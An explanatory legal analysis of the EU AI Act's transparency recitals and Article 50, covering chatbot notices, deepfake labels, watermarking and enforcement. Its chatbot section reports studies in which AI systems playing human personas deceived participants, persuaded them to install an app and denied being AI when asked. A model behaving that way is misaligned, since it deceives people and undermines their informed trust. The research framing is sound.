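# The EU AI Act's recitals on transparency, marking of synthetic content and deepfakes (recitals 132–137)

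## What the six recitals say and what legal force they have

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Like other EU regulations, it begins with numbered paragraphs called recitals, which give the lawmakers' reasons for the rules in the articles that follow. Recitals 132 to 137 give the reasons for Article 50, which requires companies and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or with certain images, sound, video or text that came from one.

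For example, a woman in Lyon might scroll past a video in which a well-known actor appears to praise a face cream. An American cosmetics company made the video with an AI generator, without filming the actor, and there is no on-screen notice of this. She taps through to the shop and types a question, and a chatbot presented as "Sophie from customer care" answers within a second.

Under Article 50, the firm that supplies the video generator must ensure that the clip carries a machine-readable sign of its AI origin (marking). The cosmetics company must add a disclosure that viewers can see or hear without any tool (labelling), because the clip is a deepfake, roughly a realistic AI imitation that could pass for the real thing. The firm that supplies the chatbot must design it so that customers learn they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Article 50 also requires anyone using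 a system that reads people's emotions, or sorts them by biometric features such as age or gender, to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines) give the example of a computer game that records the player's face to capture emotions and shows a pop-up notice before the game starts.

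### Providers and deployers

The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers are responsible for the chatbot notice and the marking. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority and is responsible for the labels and the notice about emotion recognition. Personal, non-professional use is excluded, so someone who makes a deepfake for a family party doesn't have to label it.

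An organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. The European Commission considers a public authority a provider if it builds a chatbot and launches it under its own name. It also considers a company a provider if it retrains another firm's generator and rebrands it. If that company then uses the system to make deepfakes, it must mark them as a provider and label them as a deployer.

The deployer is whoever controls the use of the AI system. An advertising agency that chooses to work with AI is a deployer, but the client who merely orders the advertisement is not, and the agency's designers do not count as separate deployers. If the cosmetics company had left all such choices to an agency, the agency would have had to label the advertisement. The social network that showed the clip is not a deployer either, since it only passes on what others made. The Commission "strongly" encourages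 such platforms to preserve markings, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. Being based outside the EU does not exempt the cosmetics company, because it aimed its advertisement at viewers in the Union. A foreign deployer is exempt only if its content reaches the EU through channels that it could neither foresee nor control.

### The recitals one by one

| Recital | Risk or problem | Duty it supports | Limit |
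|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Impersonation and deception by systems that interact with people or generate content | Notice of an AI system, Article 50(1); notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | No notice of an AI system where its nature is obvious; exceptions for law enforcement |
| 133 | Misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation, consumer deception | Marking by providers, Article 50(2) | Only as far as technically feasible; not for standard editing or for changes that are not substantial |
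| 134 | Deepfakes that falsely appear authentic; AI text that informs the public | Labelling by deployers, Article 50(4) | Lighter disclosure for evident art, satire and fiction; no label for text under human review and editorial responsibility |
| 135 | The public's need to tell AI content from other content | Codes of practice, Article 50(7) | Codes leave the mandatory duties untouched |
| 136 | Harm to elections and public debate through very large platforms | Marking and labelling, as an aid to the platforms' own duties under the Digital Services Act | A label has no bearing on whether content is illegal |
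| 137 | None; it guards against mistaking disclosure for permission | All of Article 50 | Compliance does not make a use lawful; other disclosure duties continue |

Most of the factual argument is in Recital 133 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which starts from the premise that synthetic content "becomes increasingly hard for humans to distinguish from human-generated and authentic content". If people cannot tell by looking, the content has to carry evidence of its origin that software can read. Recital 136 adds that the largest online platforms can use this evidence. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections, and they can do that better if they can detect AI content.

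Under recital 137, complying with the AI Act's transparency obligations does not in itself make the use of an AI system or its output lawful. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, bans the use of AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A company that makes such an image breaks the law even if it fully meets its labelling duty.

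### What a recital can do in EU law

The standard authority on the legal force of recitals is the European Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998). Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of cattle with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often need a Caesarean birth. An EU directive forbade member states to obstruct the use of semen from bulls that another member state had accepted after prescribed tests, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. But the directive's preamble referred to avoiding "any impairment of the pedigree", and the Swedish court asked whether those words allowed a national exception.

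The judges held that the preamble to an EU act "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. They still read the recital alongside the article, and found no contradiction because the lawmakers meant to protect the pedigree through the prescribed tests.

In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the European Court of Justice stated a second restriction, that a recital cannot support an interpretation "clearly contrary" to a provision's wording. The case concerned export refunds for cheese. A recital said the level of refund was based on cheese for direct consumption, and a German court asked whether this excluded cheese for further processing. The Court ruled that the exporter could have its refund if the cheese fitted one of the listed product codes.

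In *FT v DW* (2023), the European Court of Justice declined to turn a purpose described in a recital into a condition that the article did not contain. A patient who suspected errors in his dental treatment wanted a free copy of his records in order to hold the dentist liable. Recital 63 of the General Data Protection Regulation presents access to one's data as a way to check that the processing is lawful, but Article 15, which creates the right, does not require a reason, and the patient won. EDI Journal's *Free disclosure of medical records*, a hostile account written for dentists, quotes the ruling that the duty applies "even where the reason for that request is not related" to the recital's purposes.

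Recitals can influence how an article is interpreted only where its wording leaves room. Recital 134 describes a deepfake as content that "appreciably resembles" existing persons, objects or events, while the binding definition in Article 3(60) says only "resembles". The article alone might cover a campaign video showing an invented politician with a serving minister's hairstyle and manner of speaking but a different face. However, the European Commission adopts "appreciably" from the recital and takes it to mean "a high level of similarity", so under its test the video could well fall outside the definition.

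Using the recital in this way is legitimate to some extent, because Article 3(60) does not specify how close the resemblance must be and a court may look to the preamble for help. But "appreciable" ordinarily means large enough to notice, which is much less than "high". The Commission's reading of the recital is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and a deployer who omits a label because the likeness was only moderate is relying on that reading.

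In other places, the article prevails over the recital. Under Recital 135 the Commission "may" encourage codes of practice, but Article 50(7) uses "shall", so the Commission must encourage them. Recital 133 lists watermarks, metadata and fingerprints among the possible marking techniques. Article 50(2) has no such list, so a provider can comply by using another technique that meets the article's standard.

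### How the text changed after 2021

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered transparency in Article 52 and a single recital, 70. Article 52 required notices for chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and disclosure of deepfakes. It did not require machine-readable marking and had no rule on text. Much of recital 70 survives, nearly word for word, in recitals 132 and 134 of the Act.

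In the draft Act, "appreciably" was in the article itself. In the final Act, the lawmakers moved the definition of a deepfake to Article 3 and dropped the word there, but kept it in the recital. A lawyer can argue that they meant to widen the definition, or that they meant to change nothing and kept the word in the recital to show this. The recitals do not explain the omission. While the Act was still a draft, Labuz (2023) had asked for its legal terms to be internally consistent so that nobody could read them against the spirit of the law.

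The rules on art and satire became stricter. The 2021 text lifted the disclosure duty where a deepfake was necessary to exercise free expression or artistic freedom, whereas the final text keeps the duty and relaxes only how the disclosure must be made.

The duty to mark AI outputs in machine-readable form was added late in the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers of generative foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators, should disclose that their content is AI-generated. The marking duty then appeared in the compromise that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached in December 2023. Recital 133 justifies it by the wide availability of generative systems, their growing capabilities and the need for new ways to trace where information comes from. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had already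 made that wide availability obvious. The 2021 proposal also left a gap because it relied on people who make deepfakes to disclose them, which fraudsters will not do. Marking gives part of that responsibility to the companies that build the tools. Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024, and the Council adopted its decision on 21 May 2024 (European Union, 2024).

### Which of the four texts bind

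Only Article 50 creates duties. The recitals are not binding, but Parliament and the Council adopted them together with the article, so a court will give them weight when interpreting it.

The Guidelines rank below both. They set out the European Commission's reading of the law, and the Commission states in them that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National inspectors will probably still consult them first.

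The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code), published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it. Section 1 contains marking measures for providers, and Section 2 contains labelling measures for deployers. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both assessed the Code as adequate.

Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance, although the European Commission advertises the Code as a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance". EU lawmakers wrote in recital 41 of the AI Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, the rule that whoever follows an approved standard counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise.

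Signing the Code has practical advantages. Supervisors will focus on whether a signatory carries out the Code's measures. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission expects it to identify the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. The Commission also expects such companies to receive more requests for information. Authorities may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when they set a fine. A signatory that opts out of part of the Code loses these advantages for that part.

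By the end of July 2026 about 190 organisations had signed, roughly half of them small and recent companies. On 18 November the European Commission counted 266 signatories, with 103 for Section 1 and 219 for Section 2, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The Section 1 count overstates the number of providers with a legal duty, because firms that sell marking tools or supply only models may also sign that section.

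### Dates, supervisors and fines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. For generative systems already on the market before that day, the AI Omnibus gave providers a grace period that covered only marking and ended on 2 December 2026. If such a system was a chatbot that also generated images, its provider had to ensure from August that it was identified as AI, but could leave the images unmarked until December.

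Nobody has to mark or label images, sound or video generated before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the duty to label depends on the date of publication, so an article that an AI system wrote in July 2026 and a website published in September needs a label, unless the exception for human review and editorial responsibility applies.

Authorities in each member state enforce Article 50 by default. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Omnibus also put it in charge of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office supervises deployers only where they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. In the Lyon example, it would pursue a missing mark if the generator's provider had also developed the underlying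 model. A national authority would pursue the cosmetics company over the missing label. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the woman in Lyon, may complain.

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion risks a fine of up to EUR 60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of EUR 10 million risks at most EUR 300,000. The AI Omnibus extended that rule to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. EU institutions face fines of up to EUR 750,000.

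## A chatbot or AI agent that talks to people

Under recital 132, people should be told when they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not the Act classes it as high-risk. The notice is meant to counter impersonation and deception. Providers should consider people whose age or disability makes them vulnerable, and notices should come in formats that people with disabilities can use. Article 50(1) requires the provider to build the notice into the chatbot, regardless of who later installs it.

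### A shop's help chatbot

"Sophie from customer care", the chatbot in the Lyon example, falls under Article 50(1) if it meets four conditions set out by the European Commission. It must be an AI system. A chatbot that composes its replies with a language model qualifies, but a chat window that returns stored answers under fixed rules does not. The provider must also intend it to interact, which means an exchange in both directions. One question and one reply are enough, but a spam filter that only collects feedback does not interact.

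The interaction must be direct. If a shop employee had an AI tool draft each answer, then properly checked and sent it, the customer would be dealing with the employee, and the supplier would not have to give notice. An interaction with the AI is still direct even if an employee could step in. The remaining condition is that the system interacts with a natural person, which excludes traffic between machines, such as two programs exchanging stock levels. Sophie meets all four conditions.

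The supplier could still leave out the notice if it were obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that Sophie is an AI. This standard comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The European Commission applies it by asking who is likely to use the system, and then how much an average member of that audience would notice. Anyone can open a shop's website, including children and people with little experience of AI, and a human first name makes the chatbot harder to recognise. The Commission also points out that people may know chatbots exist without recognising one in a conversation. It limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that need a notice.

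A coding assistant open only to professional developers falls within the exception. Its users have no reason to expect a human, and their training lets them see at once that software generated the suggestions. The exception would be much harder to justify for the same assistant on a public website for beginners.

The wording of Article 50(1) appears more lenient than the Commission's position. It refers to one reasonably well-informed person, but the Commission withholds the exception from systems open to the public if vulnerable users would find the AI less obvious. A popular app that its maker advertises as an AI chatbot could therefore qualify for the exception under the article's wording but not under the Commission's position. The Commission is not always so strict, since it accepts the exception for AI in home appliances that only helps to run the appliance, although children and older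 people use those too. Providers have little reason to fight over the point in court when they can comply by displaying one sentence on the screen.

### Whether people can tell

Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes a Turing test that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran with 284 students and online participants. Each judge texted a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then picked which one they thought was human. Random guessing would pick the AI 50% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test with 205 new participants, 15-minute chats and the newer GPT-5, judges picked the model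 59% of the time.

The persona made most of the difference. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's comment that the models may not be able to work out "what it would take to appear human-like". A supplier that gives its chatbot a name and a chatty manner has done part of that work for the model. Even 36% is far from "almost no doubt", and these judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, whereas customers are not usually looking for one.

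In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would text with two people for a week, without revealing that one was an AI agent posing as a human. Participants trusted the AI partner more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, against 18% for the human. Some participants had become suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them concluded they were talking to a person. The sample was small and came mostly from a university, so the percentages are rough.

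*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the opposite. Its 1,500 British participants chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy in polished, fact-filled prose. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Hindsight may have inflated the figure, since 20 of the 22 participants in the study by Gressel and colleagues correctly identified the AI partner once they learned that there had been one. Still, a supplier whose chatbot is not designed to seem human can fairly argue that most adults used to online surveys would recognise it as AI.

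That argument is weaker for other audiences. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken Turing test in English and Chinese in which the participants most familiar with AI judged correctly 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. None of the speech systems passed for human. The gap between participants supports the Commission's advice to consider how much the audience knows about AI.

### Which notices are enough

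Article 50(1) prescribes no wording or format. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that there is no code of practice for chatbot notices, so providers choose their own measures, using the Guidelines as a reference. The Guidelines sort common notices roughly as follows.

| Notice | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| A banner or first message: "You are interacting with an AI system" | Yes |
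| A spoken statement at the start of a phone call | Yes |
| A clause in the terms and conditions | No, because customers can easily miss it |
| "I'm your assistant" | No, because a human can be an assistant too |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No, because it does not identify the chatbot |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No, because it names a technology without explaining that the customer is talking to a machine |
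| A distinctive tone | No, though it can help blind users alongside words |
| A watermark or metadata | No, because customers cannot perceive it |

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders where the risk is greater. Examples include chatbots that talk to children, give health or financial advice, or handle complaints, and AI companions, whose users may become attached to or dependent on them. Sophie may therefore need reminders if customers can use it to dispute a bill. The Commission also warns against showing so many notices that people start to ignore them.

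A chatbot must also answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of that question to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, each playing a human persona, and repeated each version 20 times per model. None of the answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the result shows that a developer's instructions could completely override a model's training to be open about being an AI. Article 50 covers AI systems, not the underlying models, so the duty falls on whoever builds the persona into a product. A supplier that lets shops write their own instructions for Sophie would have to make sure those instructions cannot switch off the truthful answer.

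Recital 132 calls for accessible formats in general, while Article 50(5) requires only that notices meet the "applicable accessibility requirements", which come from other EU laws on public-sector websites and on certain products and services. The European Commission writes in one passage as though every notice must be accessible, but accepts in another that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements to those laws. The second reading fits the article better.

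### What a notice changes

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment from 2019, covered more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect when a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure at the start reduced the chance of a response by about 11%. Some of the difference may be because the drivers were called about work rather than sold something.

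Xu and colleagues also had the chatbot use filler words and interjections, which improved results even when it had disclosed that it was a chatbot. A company can therefore comply with Article 50(1) and recover some of the lost business by making the voice sound more human. Article 50(1) does not forbid this, although a caller who missed the opening sentence would then have fewer clues that they were talking to a machine.

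The European Commission says recital 132 is also meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance on AI and adjust how far they trust it. The recital's text mentions only impersonation and deception. The difference matters because the best available test, an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, suggests that a notice has little effect on trust. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, chatted with a chatbot and rated the policy again.

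In one experiment, people who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position. A second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and a permanent banner, and moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label along with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal, and moved only 6.3 points. Nearly everyone in the second group remembered the label, so they had not overlooked it. The researchers used a single model and chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other cases. But a notice that only confirms what people already know cannot be expected to make them more careful, and its value is to people who would otherwise have taken the machine for a human.

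### A personal agent that emails a stranger

Suppose Marta asks her AI agent to find a second-hand piano, and the agent emails a seller. The agent is subject to Article 50(1) because it writes and sends the message itself. If Marta checked the draft and sent it from her own account, the seller would be dealing with her. The agent's provider is responsible for disclosure but cannot know whom the agent will contact. The European Commission therefore expects providers to build and instruct agents to disclose that they are AI whenever they are reasonably likely to be dealing with a human, including an employee who replies on a company's behalf. A label at the top of the email would be enough. The agent should also identify itself to Marta at key steps, such as when it asks her to authorise the purchase.

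The Commission also wants the agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they "are interacting with an AI system", and recital 132 uses the same words. The best argument for the Commission's position is that recital 132 also addresses impersonation. An agent that signs its emails "Marta" is impersonating her, and signing them "AI agent acting for Marta" would fix that. But an email that openly comes from an AI agent for an unnamed buyer impersonates nobody, and Marta may have good reasons to withhold her name until she has seen the piano.

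The Commission argues that people should know who delegated authority to the agent and who answers for what it does. These reasons are sensible, but they do not come from recital 132. In *FT v DW* the Court of Justice refused to add a condition to an article even though a recital offered some support for it, and recital 132 offers even less support here. Disclosing the principal is therefore better understood as good practice than as a legal duty. It also may not make people much warier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the group with only the AI label was as easy to persuade as the group without it.

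The Commission similarly stretches recital 132's protection of vulnerable groups. Under the recital, providers need to consider these groups only as far as their system "is intended to interact with those groups as well", but the Commission extends this to systems "reasonably likely" to reach them. The extension changes nothing for a shop chatbot, because a system intended for the whole public is intended for its older and disabled members too, and the words "as well" support that reading. It matters for something like a tax adviser's research tool that teenagers discover and use for homework, because the provider never intended that use, however likely it was. Article 50(5) is a stronger basis for the extension, since it requires notices to be "clear", and a notice that a foreseeable user cannot understand is arguably not clear to that user.

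### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The notice that deployers must give under Article 50(3) covers more than emotions, age and gender. Recital 132 also mentions systems that use biometric data to infer people's intentions or to sort them by ethnic origin or tattoos. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from their faces could give notice with a sign at each entrance to the room. The European Commission also applies the duty to later analysis of recordings. The notice does not have to explain why the museum wants the data, since data protection law covers that.

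### Police use of AI

Suppose the police run an AI agent that poses as a buyer in an online drug market. Article 50(1) allows the provider to leave out the notice if the law authorises the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, with safeguards for other people's rights. According to the European Commission, the law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use but need not name the AI system. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on the exception, which fits the article because the exception depends on the system's purpose.

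A chatbot on a police website that takes burglary reports must carry the notice, because the exception in Article 50(1) does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes. The Commission applies the same rule to a bank's AI fraud hotline. If the police used one system both undercover and to answer the public, they could omit the notice only in the undercover work.

Article 50 has similar exceptions for marking, labelling and the notice about emotion recognition, but not the special rule on crime reports. The standard for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation is looser, since the law only has to permit the use. For text, the Commission gives the example of an AI-written police warning about a terrorist threat, which officers could post on social media without human review or a label if the law authorised it.

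The Commission cites no recital for any of these exceptions. The only reason given in recitals 132 to 137 is a passing reference in recital 132 to "the special need of law enforcement". That need is clear in the drug-market case, where a notice would end the operation with the first message. The police gain nothing by misleading a burglary victim, which probably explains the rule on crime reports. The exception is harder to justify for the terrorism warning, because the police have no evident need to hide that AI wrote a text addressed to everyone. A court could cite recital 132's description of the exceptions as "targeted" in favour of a narrow reading, but Article 50(4) does not require the police to show that a label would have hindered their work.

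## An image or text generator that must mark its output

According to recital 133, AI systems can produce large quantities of synthetic content that is difficult to recognise. The quantity helps explain why the mark must be machine-readable, since people could not check so much content by hand.

The argument also assumes, though the recital does not say so, that software cannot reliably recognise unmarked AI content. Otherwise nobody would have to mark it. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, reports that software trained to spot traces of AI generation can reach 80–99% accuracy on familiar material but becomes less accurate when a new generator appears. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* also treats such software as too immature to satisfy Article 50(2), so signatories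 may offer it only as an extra.

### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. The provider can attach signed metadata to the file stating that an AI system made the picture. Its software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes, and signs the hash and the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The leading format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A social network that supports the format can verify the signature and show "AI-generated" beside the picture.

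The signature proves that a known signer made the statement, but not that the statement is true. Fritz points out that C2PA does not require anyone to verify it, and that its specification allows expired or revoked signing certificates.

A watermark is a faint pattern that the generator adds to the picture itself. The pattern depends on a secret key, and a detector with the right key can check for it. The detector can only estimate how likely it is that the watermark is present, although a well-designed one very rarely finds a watermark where there is none. Providers use different schemes, so a journalist who receives the flood picture without knowing its source would have to try one detector after another.

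The provider could also store a fingerprint, a short description computed from the picture. When a copy turns up, software computes its description and searches the database for a close match. A log works similarly but stores the output itself, usually text. Both are useless to anyone who cannot query the provider's database, and a log of everything users generate is a privacy risk.

### The four requirements

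Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The European Commission defines these qualities in its Guidelines, and the Code adds ways to test for them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Test under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The provider can detect its marks, and people can use the result to recognise AI content | Whether people can access and understand the result; no numerical measure |
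| Reliable | Detection is accurate in normal conditions across the variety of the system's output | Error rates on marked and other content |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The same error rates after such changes |
| Interoperable | Detection works across providers, whatever technique each one uses | Established standards for metadata now; a common route to watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

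In March 2026, before either text was final, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues objected in *Transparency as Architecture* that the Act defines none of the four words in a way engineers can measure. The definitions above answer part of the objection but set no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal ones. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) adds that Article 50 requires no shared test, no independent audit and no detector outside the provider's control. Two providers could therefore both report low error rates that nobody can compare. Shared tests are starting to appear, such as the open benchmark for images, audio and video in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026).

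Schmitt and colleagues also argue that "reliability" is a poor fit for generative systems, because they give different outputs for the same request. This objection is weaker, because the Commission applies the word to the detection of marks, and a detector can have a low error rate however much the outputs vary. The variation even helps, because watermarking requires some choice among possible outputs.

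Providers must meet the four requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission considers a solution feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, so providers do not have to use experimental research. The test is objective, so a lack of engineers does not exempt a start-up. But the start-up may use a marking tool from the model's developer or another company.

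Article 50(2) also takes the cost of implementation into account. The Commission accepts metadata alone for something like a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the vehicle, and requires no marking for certain technical documents that stay inside a company. The text of Article 50(2) gives little support for the second concession. The article's first sentence requires marking, and feasibility and cost appear only in the next sentence, which governs how good the marking must be.

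### Why the Code asks for two layers

The Code gives signatories less choice than recital 133's open list of techniques. For images, sound, video and formatted documents, they must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark. Either mark can be lost in ordinary handling or deliberately removed, so each backs up the other. Signatories may add fingerprints or logs but cannot rely on those alone.

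The Code's drafters mention privacy, security, scale and cost as reasons for caution about logging. Accuracy does not explain the exclusion of logs. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, the companion study to Fritz's, rated logging as good as watermarking at telling AI text from human text, and better at coping with later edits. A provider that has not signed the Code can still argue that its log meets the four requirements, because the Guidelines accept a single technique if it meets them all. Signatories may switch to another technique once they can prove that it works at least as well.

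### Marking plain text

Text in a chat window has no file around it to hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Puccetti describes the best-known way to hide a signal in these choices. Before each step, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly in half and makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways. A detector with the key repeats the splits and counts the tokens that fall in the favoured halves.

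A human writer knows nothing about the key, so each token has an even chance of falling in the favoured half. In a text of T tokens, chance alone would put about T/2 there, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). If the detector counts g favoured tokens, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance predicts. Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share to 60%.

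| Tokens (T) | Favoured tokens (g) | Score (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 |

The bias is the same in all three texts, but chance becomes a less plausible explanation as the text gets longer. If a detector flagged every text that scored at least 2.83, the 200-token score before rounding, it would wrongly flag about 230 of every 100,000 human texts. It would also miss roughly half of the watermarked 200-token texts, because their scores scatter around 2.83.

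A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires longer texts. At Puccetti's example threshold of 4, only about 3 in 100,000 human texts would be flagged by chance, but a text with 60% favoured tokens would need 400 tokens to reach it. Puccetti suggests that busy services may want fewer than one false alarm in a million, which would take about 565 tokens at the same share. A stronger bias towards favoured tokens lets shorter texts reach the threshold, but it can also push the model towards worse words. In his example, a watermarked passage with 72 favoured tokens out of 100 scores 4.4, while an unmarked one with 51 out of 91 scores 1.15.

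The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A short product review or social media post can therefore go unmarked, even though a manipulation campaign "at scale", one of recital 133's concerns, could consist entirely of such posts. Puccetti cites a technique that detected marked text of only 35 tokens, although its success depended on how predictable the text was. The Code's drafters expect the 200-token threshold to fall as methods improve.

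The Code also lets signatories restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until more reliable tools exist. This protects a student whose own essay happens to score 2.9. The restriction is defensible while the tools are this uncertain, but it prevents ordinary readers from checking a suspicious text themselves, even though the European Commission says elsewhere that providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content.

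Predictable text remains a weakness, since a list of dates or a quotation from a statute gives the software few words to choose between. The objection that watermarks spoil AI writing has less support. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that experts rejected this claim when Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models. *Watermarks Without Verification* puts the loss of quality between negligible and small, and notes that Google had introduced text watermarking two years earlier with far less public attention. Puccetti adds that marking takes little computing power compared with generating the text.

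### Edits and source code

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems "to the extent" that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Recital 133 instead describes the editing exemption as covering systems that "primarily" perform that function. Under the recital's wording, a photo editor might be entirely exempt because most of its tools only crop and sharpen. The article prevails, and the European Commission exempts only the minor changes such a system makes. Its examples include the following:

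| No marking needed | Marking needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing dust spots or red eyes from a photo | Removing a person so that the photo's meaning changes |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Brightening a dark photo | Changing someone's skin colour |
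| A synthetic voice that lets a disabled person communicate | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

The exemption for translation does not fit the Commission's own test, under which an alteration is substantial if the system significantly changes the input or its meaning. A translation replaces every word of the input, so the exemption makes sense only if preserving the meaning is enough. A faithful summary would then also have some claim to exemption, although it leaves things out. Schmitt and colleagues argue convincingly that automated fact-checkers do not qualify as editing tools, because they determine whether claims are true.

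The Commission also excludes source code, including comments within it, because it considers that Article 50(2) is meant to protect people from deception, whereas code is written for computers to run. But the article covers "text" without excepting code, and the Commission defines text as characters that humans can read and interpret. Code fits that definition, since programmers read it. The exclusion therefore rests on the purpose in recital 133. In *FT v DW*, the Court of Justice refused to let a recital's purpose narrow a patient's right, and it could refuse to let one narrow this duty. The practical case for the exclusion is better than the legal one, since few people are misled by not knowing that AI wrote a program.

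### Detectors and platforms

Recital 135 supports codes of practice that make detection accessible and encourage cooperation between the companies involved. Under the Code, signatories provide a detector for every type of mark they use, normally for free. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but they may not charge authorities, the media, researchers or civil society. The detector must show whether its answer comes from metadata or a watermark, and the provider must delete the uploaded content immediately after the check.

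Cooperation matters most when one company develops the model and another sells the app. The text watermark described above must be added while the model generates the text, so an app company that rents access to a model cannot add it afterwards. Recital 133 addresses this by allowing marking at the level of the model. The Code only encourages model developers to do this, and the app company remains responsible if they do not.

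Recital 136 covers content that reaches a very large platform with duties under the Digital Services Act. Suppose copies of the Maastricht picture spread during an election campaign, with captions blaming the government for the flood. If the copies carry metadata, the platform's software can find and label them automatically. If they carry only watermarks, the platform may have to query each provider's detector until the common method becomes available in February 2027. The Code gives signatories several options for this, including a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector, or one detector that many providers share.

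Marks help the platform only with content from generators that add them. The platform must also reduce election risks from unmarked fakes, so it cannot treat an unmarked picture as authentic.

### How many generators mark their images

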